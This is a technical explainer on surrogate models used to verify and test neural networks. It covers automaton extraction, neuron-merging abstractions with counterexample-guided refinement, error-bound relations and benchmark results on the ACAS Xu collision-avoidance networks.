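# Surrogate models for verifying and testing neural networks

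## What a surrogate model is and why verification uses one

A surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate another system and be analysed in its place. When that system is a neural network (a program that computes its output from numerical weights adjusted by training), the surrogate may be a small finite-state machine, a decision tree or a network with fewer neurons. The network being imitated is called the target network. Engineers use surrogates to prove that a network obeys a rule and to search for inputs on which it breaks one, because both are hard to do on the network itself. They then also have to check whether what is true of the surrogate is true of the target network.

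*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a recurrent neural network that reads documents in XML, a text format in which an opening tag marks where an element begins and a closing tag marks where it ends. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. After the last symbol, the network accepts or rejects the document. It must never accept a document in which some opening tag has no later closing tag of the same kind. For example, it may accept a document that opens "book", opens "author", closes "author" and closes "book", but it must reject the same document without the closing "author" tag.

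R is the network, A is the rule, and L(·) is the set of sequences each accepts. The requirement is L(R) ⊆ L(A), which means the rule permits every sequence the network accepts. A network that rejected every sequence would pass, because the check covers only the written requirement, and this one doesn't require the network to accept anything.

### Verification and testing

Verification tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input to a network. Testing runs the network on chosen inputs and looks for one that breaks the property. A failing test disproves the property, but passing tests prove it only if they cover every possible input.

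Either way, someone has to state the property precisely. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it would be hard to specify when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. People verify narrower properties, such as that a small change to an image does not change the label the network gives it.

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) defines a verification query for feedforward networks, which take an input of fixed size and pass it through their layers once. The query has three parts: a network N, a condition P on the input, and a condition Q on the output that describes the bad outcome. The verifier looks for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. Such an x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

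One of their illustrations is small enough to check by hand. The network has one input x, two hidden neurons and the output max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x). The function max(0, ·), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 2 while x lies between −1 and 1. The largest output in that range is exactly 2, at x = −1, so the query has no solution and the property holds. If the limit is 1.5 instead, x = −0.9 is a counterexample, with output 1.8.

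### Why the network itself is hard to check

The hand calculation works because each ReLU has only two modes, on and off. Fixing which ReLUs are on makes the whole network linear, and standard methods can then solve the remaining problem in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 possible on/off patterns, about 2 × 10^90.

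Clever algorithms skip most of the on/off patterns, but none can be fast on every network unless P = NP, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues published that result first, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, fixed gaps in both halves of the proof. One half has to show that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the proposed solution, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern instead.

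The other half encodes 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part clauses. The encoding needs inputs that behave like 0 or 1, but the original construction also allowed values in between. The repaired version computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output.

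This result concerns the worst case, and many individual networks can still be verified. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that solvers for one widely used class of NP-hard problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. Still, Elboher and colleagues describe network size as a severe limit on verification tools, and some other kinds of network are harder to verify. According to *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verification is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and probably harder) for some properties of quantized networks, which store their numbers in a few bits. For certain networks that operate on graphs, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case.

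The XML network poses a different problem. Its input can be of any length, and its state is a vector of real numbers, so it might reach infinitely many states. Bollig proves that even a basic question about simple recurrent networks is undecidable, namely whether a network gives at least one sequence a score of one half or more. The proof shows that these networks can reproduce every probabilistic finite automaton, a type of random state machine for which the same question was already known to be undecidable. A real computer stores only finitely many digits, but fifty state values of 32 bits each still allow 2^1600 combinations.

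Testing avoids these problems, but it can miss rare failures. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained a network to recognise simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, but it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. With 38 characters to choose from, there are about three billion sequences of that length alone. Weiss and colleagues found the error by comparing the network with a surrogate, in a search that took 1.6 seconds. Random sampling, used in place of that search, found nothing new in 400 seconds.

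*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) illustrates the worst case for testing with a machine that works like a combination lock. Its states form a row. In each state, one letter moves the machine forward and any other letter sends it back to the start. The fault is in the last state, so a tester who has not tried the exact combination cannot tell this machine from a faultless one. With n states and p letters, finding the fault takes on the order of p^(n−1) steps, which is ten billion for 11 states and 10 letters. Trained networks are presumably not often like this, but tests alone cannot rule it out for a given network.

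The time each test takes also matters. A classifier processes an input in milliseconds, but if the network steers a vehicle, one test is a whole simulated drive. At ten seconds per drive, a million tests take nearly four months on one machine.

### What the surrogate changes

Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a finite-state machine that behaves much like the XML network a surrogate model. In their experiments on randomly generated rules, the surrogates had 26 states on average, and the machines that defined the rules had at most 30. A computer can follow a 26-state surrogate and the rule's machine side by side through at most 780 pairs of states, looking for a reachable pair in which the surrogate accepts and the rule rejects. This is a simple case of model checking, in which an algorithm decides whether every run of a finite model satisfies a property. The check covers sequences of every length,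 because a long sequence only revisits the same pairs.

If the search finds a bad sequence, running the target network on it once shows whether the network accepts it too. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious, an artefact of the surrogate. If the search finds nothing, what that implies about the network depends on how the surrogate was made. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (2025), which extracts surrogates from sequence classifiers, cautions that its theorem's guarantee covers only the surrogate, so the network may still change its answer where the surrogate does not.

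Compression also produces a smaller model, but engineers put that model into service in place of the original, which they never do with a surrogate. Bollig mentions the case where a much smaller network gives the same label as the original on every input in some set, so it can safely replace the original on those inputs. It is a benefit if a compressed network happens to correct some of the original's mistakes, but a surrogate that does so hides the mistakes the analyst is looking for.

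Ordinary distillation trains a small "student" network on the outputs of a large "teacher". The usual aim is a student that performs well with little compute, and it may be as opaque as the teacher. Distillation can produce a surrogate if the student can be analysed and someone measures how well it matches the teacher.

In engineering, "surrogate model" often means the reverse, where a neural network stands in for a slow physics simulation, such as one of airflow over a wing.

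Vidal and Ferry list surrogate models among the tools for explaining a network's decisions to people, and warn that such explanations can be misleading or unstable. A rough explanation may still help its reader, but a proof has to be more exact.

### The kinds of surrogate

The surrogate closest to the original is a smaller network. Elboher and colleagues merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. This makes it an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. For example, if the original computes max(0, x) + max(0, 2x), a single neuron computing 2·max(0, 2x) can replace the pair. At x = 1, the original gives 3 and the surrogate gives 4. Any upper bound on the surrogate's output also holds for the original's.

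A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states and reads symbols one at a time. The current state and the symbol determine the next state, and the DFA accepts or rejects the input depending on the state it ends in. The XML rule for a single kind of tag needs two states, "clear" and "owed". An opening tag leads to "owed", a closing tag leads to "clear", and the DFA accepts if it ends in "clear".

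A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) gives each state a probability distribution over what comes next, so it can model a system that generates sequences. For example, if "clear" assigns probability 0.6 to an opening tag and 0.4 to the end of the document, and "owed" assigns 0.9 to a closing tag and 0.1 to another opening tag, then a document consisting of one opening tag followed by one closing tag has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.216.

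A weighted automaton assigns a number to each sequence by multiplying a starting vector, one matrix per symbol, and a final vector. Bollig works through a two-state example in which the weights are probabilities, though in general they need not be. All the weight starts on state 1. The symbol α leaves one third of it on state 1 and moves two thirds to state 2, β swaps the weights of the two states, and the score is the weight that ends up on state 1. So α scores 1/3, and α followed by β scores 2/3.

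A Markov chain takes no input and moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, if a task continues with probability 0.7, finishes with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.1 at each step, the probability that it eventually fails is 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or one third. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses Markov chains as surrogates for networks that generate sequences one symbol at a time.

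A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to an input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. A tree that imitates a braking controller might test whether the gap ahead is under 20 metres and, if so, whether it is closing faster than 5 metres per second, and brake only if both are true. Each branch describes a region of inputs, and an analyst can check the whole region at once.

### Black-box and white-box access

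The kind of surrogate an analyst can build depends on their access to the network. Black-box access covers only the network's inputs and outputs, while white-box access adds the weights and the internal activations, which are the values that neurons take while the network runs. Merging neurons requires the weights. Learning a DFA can work from accept-or-reject answers alone, although Weiss and colleagues also used the network's state vectors to look for disagreements between the DFA and the network. Each query reveals far more if the network returns a list of probabilities for the next symbol instead of a yes or no.

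### Where the idea came from

Dana Angluin's 1987 paper *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* introduced the learning algorithm L*. The learner can ask whether the unknown machine accepts a particular sequence (a membership query) or whether a proposed deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is correct on every sequence (an equivalence query). If the proposed DFA is wrong, the learner receives a sequence on which it fails. Given truthful answers about a language that some DFA recognises, L* finds the smallest such DFA in a polynomial number of steps. The paper dealt with formal languages and did not discuss neural networks.

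Extraction from networks started separately. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) took a trained recurrent network, divided the range of each state value into equal intervals, and treated each combination of intervals, or cell, as one state of a DFA. They found the transitions by following the network from cell to cell. With two intervals per value, the 8 state values in their demonstrations give 256 cells, but 50 values would give 2^50, or about 10^15. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on their own larger networks, it could not finish a DFA in 1,000 seconds, and the partial DFAs often had more than 60,000 states.

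Peled and colleagues combined learning and model checking in 1999 to check hardware and software whose internal workings the tester cannot see. Their method, black-box checking, assumes that the tester can reset the system and knows its input alphabet, that the system is deterministic, and that there is a known upper limit on its number of states. A recurrent classifier meets all of these conditions except the last. When Khmelnitsky and colleagues applied black-box checking to recurrent networks in 2020, they therefore compared the surrogate with the network by random sampling instead of relying on a state limit.

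## Deciding what a result about the surrogate must prove about the network

Khmelnitsky and colleagues could check their surrogate on sequences of every length, but they compared it with the network only on random samples. If a check finds no violations in the surrogate, what that proves about the network depends on how the surrogate and the network are related. Most work on surrogates relies on one of four relations.

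The four are easiest to compare when the property comes with a safety margin, a number that is positive if the system satisfies the property and negative if it doesn't. If a car must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle and its closest approach is 2.3 metres, the margin is 0.3 metres. Let m(x) be the network's margin on input x and s(x) the surrogate's. If the surrogate allows several behaviours on the same input, s(x) is the lowest margin among them.

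| Relation | Condition | What follows for the network if the surrogate's lowest margin is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | s(x) = m(x) for every x | Its lowest margin is also 0.30 |
| Over-approximation | s(x) ≤ m(x) for every x | Its margin is at least 0.30 on every input |
| Error of at most δ | s(x) and m(x) differ by at most δ for every x | With δ = 0.12, its margin is at least 0.18 on every input |
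| Error of at most δ, except with probability ε | s(x) and m(x) differ by at most δ with probability at least 1 − ε, for x from a stated distribution | With δ = 0.12 and ε = 0.05, its margin is at least 0.18 on at least 95% of inputs from that distribution |

### Failures and passes

A single run on a deterministic network shows whether a counterexample from the surrogate is real, even if nobody has measured how good the surrogate is. A pass on the surrogate can't be confirmed this way. In the procedure of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, the verdict "property satisfied" means only that, with confidence at least 1 − γ, the total probability of the sequences the network wrongly accepts is below ε.

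Replay takes more work when the target is random. If a surrogate predicts a fault with probability 0.2, the analyst has to run the network many times to estimate how often it occurs.

Sometimes none of the four relations holds. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the camera of a simulated emergency-braking system with an image generator and reached a verdict on over 80% of the possible states. They compared the generator's images with camera images held out from training, but this comparison does not bound the generator's error on other images. The verdicts therefore apply to braking with the generator in place of the camera. They carry over to the real system "to the extent that this model is faithful", in the paper's words.

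### Equality and over-approximation

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) gives a condition under which a smaller feedforward network computes exactly the same function as the original. Two neurons in a layer can merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each merged group in the previous layer. In one example, a neuron receives weights 1 and 3 from two earlier neurons that have already merged, and another neuron in its layer receives weights 2 and 2. The two earlier neurons always output the same value v, so both later neurons receive 4v and can merge if their biases and activation functions also match.

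If the surrogate exactly equals the network, every proof and every counterexample carries over from the surrogate to the network. But Prabhakar notes that many networks have few neurons that can be merged while preserving exact equality. For recurrent networks, a DFA can equal the network only if the network's language is regular, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues expect to be rare.

An over-approximation is easier to get. In the earlier example, where 2·max(0, 2x) replaced max(0, x) + max(0, 2x), the surrogate proves that the output never exceeds 4 for x between 0 and 1. It can't prove a limit of 3.5, because it gives 3.6 at x = 0.9, while the original gives 2.7 there and never exceeds 3 in this range. This counterexample is spurious, so the analyst has to refine the surrogate and try again. A surrogate that allowed every output would also be an over-approximation, but it would prove nothing.

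An over-approximation includes every behaviour of the network and may include others. If all of these behaviours obey a rule, the network obeys it too. But finding a behaviour in the over-approximation doesn't prove that the network can produce it, because it may be one of the additions.

For systems that change over time, the corresponding relation is reachset conformance. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) require the set of outputs that the model can reach at each time step to contain the set that the real system can reach, for every admissible starting state and input sequence. If the model's set never touches the unsafe region, the real system is safe. However, they can test containment only on a finite number of measured runs, so they choose the smallest sets that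 contain all the measurements. The guarantee then becomes statistical, and the evidence may show only that the model over-approximates the real system with some probability.

### Error bounds

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) defines surrogates by their error. Each simulation has a parameter value θ from a set Θ, such as a car's starting position and speed, and produces a trajectory ξ_θ. γ(ξ_θ) is a number computed from the trajectory, such as its safety margin. The surrogate μ̂ predicts this number from θ without running the simulation.

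- μ̂ is a δ-surrogate if |γ(ξ_θ) − μ̂(θ)| ≤ δ for every θ in Θ.
- μ̂ is a (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate if P(|γ(ξ_θ) − μ̂(θ)| ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε, where θ follows a distribution that the user supplies.

With a δ-surrogate, the true margin differs from the predicted margin by at most δ. If the lowest prediction is 0.30 and δ is 0.12, the true margin is at least 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. If the lowest prediction is 0.10, the true margin could be as low as −0.02, and the check is inconclusive. If the lowest prediction is −0.20, the true margin at that input is at most −0.08, so the violation is established without a replay.

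Fan and colleagues call a region of parameter values safe if the lowest prediction minus δ is above zero, unsafe if the highest prediction plus δ is below zero, and unknown otherwise. With a (δ, ε)-surrogate, a "safe" verdict means that the system obeys the rule with probability at least 1 − ε.

That probability is an average over the whole region, and the exceptions may not be spread evenly. Suppose ε is 0.05 and 5% of drives are in fog. The surrogate could be badly wrong on every foggy drive and still meet the definition. The guarantee also no longer holds if fog becomes more common than the supplied distribution assumes.

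When the systems themselves are random, the surrogate's own failure probability must be added to that of the error bound. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*. They also prove that the margin shrinks by an amount that depends on the error bound. (They use the letters δ and ε the other way round.) For the standard margin, that amount is δ when the error is measured as the largest gap between the two trajectories at any time. So if the surrogate's margin is at least 0.30 with probability 0.98, and the error is at most 0.12 with probability 0.95, the target's margin is at least 0.18 with probability at least 0.93.

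A bound that holds on every input usually requires the target's weights or equations. Prabhakar also lets neurons merge when their biases and incoming weights only nearly match, and derives a bound on the change in the output. This bound grows quickly with depth. For example, with 10 ReLU neurons per layer and no weight above 0.5 in absolute value, each further layer multiplies the accumulated error by up to 10. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) instead joins the large and small networks into one, feeds both the same input and bounds the difference between their outputs.

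In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) turn an error bound into an over-approximation. Here the neural network is the surrogate rather than the target, which is a set of differential equations. A solver searches the whole region for a point where the surrogate's error exceeds the bound. If no such point exists, they add to the surrogate every possible disturbance up to the size of the bound. Every trajectory of the original system is then also a trajectory of the surrogate, so if the surrogate is safe, the original is too.

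*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a polynomial fitted to observed trajectories. It subtracts the polynomial's error from the margin proved for the polynomial, and if the remainder is positive, that margin holds for the true system. But the experiment does not show how to bound the error everywhere when the true system is unknown, and a good fit to the observed points does not provide that bound.

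### How errors build up over a sequence

Many surrogates imitate a network one step at a time, as a PDFA does when it predicts the next symbol, and small errors at each step can add up to a large one. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the network's and the surrogate's next-symbol distributions are within η of each other after every possible history, then their distributions over runs of T steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − η)^T.

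The proof is a coupling argument, which runs the two systems side by side and makes their random choices agree as often as possible. Suppose the network continues with probability 0.61 and the surrogate with probability 0.60, and each otherwise stops. The total variation distance between them is 0.01. Let both continue with probability 0.60, both stop with probability 0.39, and the network continue while the surrogate stops with probability 0.01. Each system keeps its original probabilities, and the two agree 99% of the time. The same construction works for any two distributions, with a probability of disagreement equal to their total variation distance.

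While the two runs agree, they share a history, so they agree on the next symbol with probability at least 1 − η. They therefore agree on all T steps with probability at least (1 − η)^T. An event can happen in one run and not the other only if the runs differ, so its probability differs between the two systems by at most 1 − (1 − η)^T.

For η = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is about 0.39. If the surrogate fails within 50 steps with probability 0.02, we can conclude only that the network does so with probability below 0.42. For η = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is about 0.63. Reducing it to 0.01 over 1,000 steps would require a per-step error of about 0.00001.

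Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this bound for Markov chains and showed that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one system never reaches a certain state, and the other moves there with probability η at each step. At η = 0.001, the systems differ little at each step, but about 63% of the second system's runs reach the state within 1,000 steps. According to *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024), the bound covers every property that depends only on a run of finite length.

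The actual error can be much smaller than the bound, because individual errors may partly cancel or not affect the property. In Bian and Abate's weather model, a surrogate with humidity divided into 1,000 intervals gave a probability of 0.3654 for two consecutive rainy days within the next three. The error bound was 0.003, but the exact probability was 0.3658, so the actual error was about 0.0004.

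The per-step condition must be defined carefully, particularly when a surrogate groups similar states together. For example, a system might have a row of 101 states, where the first always leads to a failure, the last never does, and the probability of failure falls by 0.01 from each state to the next. A method that groups each state with its nearly identical neighbours will chain all 101 together and treat the first and last as equivalent. Bian and Abate use a similar construction to show that a weaker definition of per-step closeness from earlier work allows two systems to differ completely after two steps.

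An analyst usually can't check every history, but can use an average instead. If the per-step distance averages η over histories from the network's own runs, the same coupling argument bounds the difference over a run of T steps by Tη.

A low training loss is weaker evidence. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that predicting one token at a time need not make errors grow with sequence length if the learned model gets close to the target's distribution over whole sequences. But a surrogate is deliberately simpler than its target, so often no setting of its parameters will match the target. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the error of ordinary next-token training can then grow with sequence length.

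*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens. A model with a single parameter must handle both a common context and a rare one, which comes up once in H sequences, where H is the sequence length. Every token in the rare context adds to the training loss, so training fits the rare context and gets the common one wrong. The resulting error stays roughly constant as H grows, though another parameter value would reduce it to about 1/H. Jiang and colleagues also found an efficient method that reduces the worst-case amplification from order H to order √H for the class of models they study.

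### What to settle before building a surrogate

The analyst first has to decide which behaviour matters. A surrogate that predicts only a car's safety margin can be small, but it can't be used to answer questions about fuel use. The measure of error also has to suit the property being checked. Qin and colleagues point out that if one system always outputs 0 and another always outputs some small constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between distributions, is infinite, even though the two systems would be practically the same for checking a speed limit.

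The choice of inputs determines what ε means. By default, Khmelnitsky and colleagues draw each symbol uniformly at random and end the sequence with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.1, the average length is nine symbols, and few such sequences would resemble real XML documents. If an attacker can choose the inputs, no fixed distribution is appropriate, and Qin and colleagues instead require the error to stay small on the worst input. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) make a related choice when they prove that a pruned network, one with parts removed, behaves like the original. The property they prove is based on the network's confidence and covers large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen points.

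Which relations an analyst can prove depends on their access to the network. An analyst who has the weights can try to prove a bound that holds for every input. If they can only observe inputs and outputs, no finite number of tests can rule out a fault like the one in the combination-lock machine, unless they also know something such as a limit on the number of states or on how fast the output can change.

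The required relation between the surrogate and the network depends on what the result is for. A search for failures needs no guarantee, because each failure found can be checked on the network. A poor surrogate mainly wastes time on spurious counterexamples and misses real ones. A claim that the network never fails needs equality, an over-approximation, or a δ smaller than the surrogate's lowest margin. A claim about how often the network fails needs an ε no larger than the failure rate in question. At ε = 0.05, even a very large margin can't show that a car fails on fewer than one drive in a thousand.

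## Building a smaller network that bounds the original

Elboher and colleagues merge neurons in a layer to build a smaller network whose output must never fall below the original's. Merging arbitrary pairs could break this bound, because increasing one neuron's value may raise the output while increasing another's lowers it. They therefore first rewrite the network so that increasing each hidden neuron's value can only raise the output or only lower it.

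### Sorting the neurons

The rewriting first separates positive from negative outgoing weights. Suppose a hidden neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, with weights 3 and −2. Two copies with the same incoming weights replace it. One copy keeps only the connection with weight 3, and the other keeps only the connection with weight −2. Both copies compute the same value as the original neuron, and each outgoing connection still exists once, so the network's output doesn't change.

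The second step works backwards from the output and sorts neurons by whether increasing their values raises or lowers the output. A neuron with positive outgoing weights is output-raising if it feeds output-raising neurons and output-lowering if it feeds output-lowering ones. Negative outgoing weights reverse this. A neuron that feeds both sorts is split again. The rewritten network computes exactly the same function as the original but can have up to four times as many neurons.

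The method assumes a single output, so a property that involves several outputs needs a few extra neurons to combine them into one. For example, if the bad outcome is that score y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃, two new neurons compute max(0, y₂ − y₁) and max(0, y₂ − y₃). Their sum is positive exactly when the bad outcome occurs.

### Merging two neurons

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and agree on both the sign of their outgoing weights and their effect on the output. If they are output-raising neurons j and k, the merged neuron t gets these weights:

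- from each neuron p in the layer before, the larger incoming weight: w(p, t) = max(w(p, j), w(p, k));
- to each neuron q in the layer after, the sum of the outgoing weights: w(t, q) = w(j, q) + w(k, q).

For output-lowering neurons, the smaller incoming weight replaces the larger.

For example, a network might have two output-raising neurons with incoming weights (1, −2) and (3, −1) and outgoing weights 2 and 1. The original network computes 2·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) + max(0, 3x₁ − x₂). The merged neuron has incoming weights (3, −1) and outgoing weight 3, so the surrogate computes 3·max(0, 3x₁ − x₂). On the input (2, 1), the original gives 2·0 + 5 = 5 and the surrogate gives 15.

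The surrogate's output is never lower because the merged neuron's value is at least as large as that of either neuron it replaces. This requires nonnegative incoming values. At (−1, −1), the original gives 2 and the surrogate gives 0, so the bound fails. Values from an earlier ReLU layer are never negative. The network's own inputs may be negative, but an analyst can shift them so that the lowest allowed value is zero, then adjust the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums, to compensate.

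If the merging continues until no pair is left, each hidden layer has at most four neurons, however wide it was before.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

Suppose the property is that the output is at most 10 when x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The original satisfies it, since its largest output there is 10, at (2, 0). But a verifier working on the surrogate can return (2, 1) as a counterexample, because the surrogate gives 15 at that point. The original gives 5, so the counterexample is spurious and the merge has to be undone.

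The full procedure is a loop:

1. Merge neurons to get a surrogate.
2. Run a verifier on the surrogate. If it finds no counterexample, the property holds for the original.
3. Otherwise, run the original on the counterexample. If the original breaks the property too, the property is false.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, split a merged neuron and go back to step 2.

This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that model-checking tools often use it. The process always terminates if the verifier does, because there are finitely many merges to undo. In the worst case it undoes all of them, and the last query is about a network four times the size of the original.

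Step 3 is usually the easy part, though rounding can interfere. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), the organisers' report on an annual contest between verifiers, describes counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another.

Which neurons are merged or split affects only the speed of verification, so rules of thumb are enough. One rule merges the pair of neurons whose incoming weights are most alike. To choose which neuron to split off, Elboher and colleagues use the spurious counterexample. For each connection into an original neuron, they multiply how much merging changed the connection's weight by how much it changed the neuron's value on the counterexample. They then split off the neuron with the largest product.

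In their example, three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) have merged into one with weights (4, −1). On the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons would output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron outputs 4. The largest products are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third. The rule therefore splits off the first neuron and leaves the other two merged. If the counterexample remains, the rule is applied again.

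Each refinement also makes the verifier start over on the new network. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) extends the method so that the verifier reuses information from verifying the earlier surrogate.

### Results on the collision-avoidance networks

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks, each of which takes five readings about the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible turning instructions. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers, or 310 neurons including inputs and outputs. The rewriting increases the number of hidden neurons to as many as 1,200. They used Marabou as the verifier, with a limit of 20 hours per query.

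| | 90 queries about safety rules | 900 queries about small input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the surrogate that settled the query | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

On the safety rules, merging solved 23 more queries and cut the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. The surrogates were larger on average than the original networks. Elboher and colleagues presume they were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

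The times in the second column make merging look better than it was, because the medians cover only the queries that both methods solved and leave out those on which merging ran out of time. Marabou alone solved 88 more queries.

Elboher and colleagues also compared two ways to start the loop. One merges everything it can, and the other stops merging once the surrogate breaks the property on a sample input. Merging everything was almost always faster, although they had expected the opposite because stopping early should mean fewer refinements.

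Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) later put the same tool through a harsher test in *Abstraction and Refinement*, running it on 900 ACAS Xu queries at each of four perturbation sizes with a one-hour limit. The surrogates that settled the queries were larger than the original networks, averaging between 684 and 887 hidden neurons against 300. At the largest perturbation, the tool solved 233 of the 900 queries when it started by merging everything and 327 with the other start.

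The queries were probably harder than those in the earlier test. Elboher and colleagues had asked only whether the second-best instruction could overtake the best at points where the best was far ahead, while Liu and colleagues asked whether the chosen instruction could change at all. But Liu and colleagues mainly blame the rewriting, because it quadruples the network, and the method must then merge many neurons just to get back to the original size.

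### Freezing a neuron instead of merging it

Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, sorts neurons only by whether they raise or lower the output, which at most doubles the network's size. It can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant. The constant is an upper bound on the neuron's value over the allowed inputs if the neuron raises the output, and a lower bound if it lowers the output.

Freezing proves the property in the earlier example, even though the resulting surrogate also has only one neuron left. Over the allowed inputs, the first neuron, max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), never exceeds 2. Replacing it with 2 gives a surrogate that computes 4 + max(0, 3x₁ − x₂), which never exceeds 10, so the property holds. The bound is exact here because both neurons reach their maximum on the same input. Freezing suits a neuron whose value varies little, and merging suits neurons with similar incoming weights.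 NARv picks whichever step loses the least accuracy. It also records the order of the steps, because undoing them in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer bounds the original.

At the largest perturbation on ACAS Xu, NARv solved 886 of the 900 queries, and its surrogates averaged 229 hidden neurons. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, Marabou alone solved 7 of the 25 hardest queries within ten hours each, and NARv with Marabou solved 20.

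However, another verifier, Planet, solved all 25 without any merging, in about 21 minutes on average. NARv cut that to about 10 minutes. Changing the verifier therefore helped more than shrinking the network. On a network for small colour photographs, the ranking of the verifiers reversed. Without NARv, Marabou solved 16 of 48 queries and Planet solved one. With NARv, Marabou solved 34 and Planet solved 21.

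### Merging neurons that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) chooses which neurons to merge by their values on a set of sample inputs instead of by their weights. It records each neuron's value on every input, then uses k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar points, to group the neurons in each layer whose values are close. It keeps the neuron nearest the centre of each group, leaves that neuron's incoming weights unchanged, and gives it the outgoing weights of the others in the group.

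The smaller network closely imitates the original but does not over-approximate it, because the neuron that stays may have a lower value than the ones it replaces. To make a proof on the smaller network hold for the original, Ashok and colleagues use DeepPoly, a verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron over all allowed inputs. They widen the bounds at every layer by ε, the distance between a removed neuron's list and that of its group's representative. If the correct label's final lower bound is still above the upper bounds of all other labels, they conclude that the original network is robust on that image.

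This argument has a gap, because ε comes from the sample inputs while the claim covers every altered version of an image. In the earlier example, both neurons output 0 on the samples (0, 1) and (0, 0.5), so ε is 0. If the first neuron stays, the surrogate computes 3·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂). When each coordinate of (0, 1) may change by up to 0.5, the surrogate's upper bound is 0, and adding ε leaves it at 0. Yet the original network outputs 1 at (0.5, 0.5). A sound version would need an ε that holds over the whole set of allowed changes.

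Even with ε taken from samples, the widening limits how far the network can shrink. Ashok and colleagues tested a digit classifier with six layers of 300 neurons. Without any reduction, DeepPoly proved it robust on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With the network reduced by 14.7%, they could apply proofs for 195 images to the original, in 36 minutes. At 18.1% the number fell to 63, and at 19.4% to none. DeepPoly still proved the 19.4% surrogate robust on 196 images, but the bounds had become too wide for any of those proofs to apply to the original.

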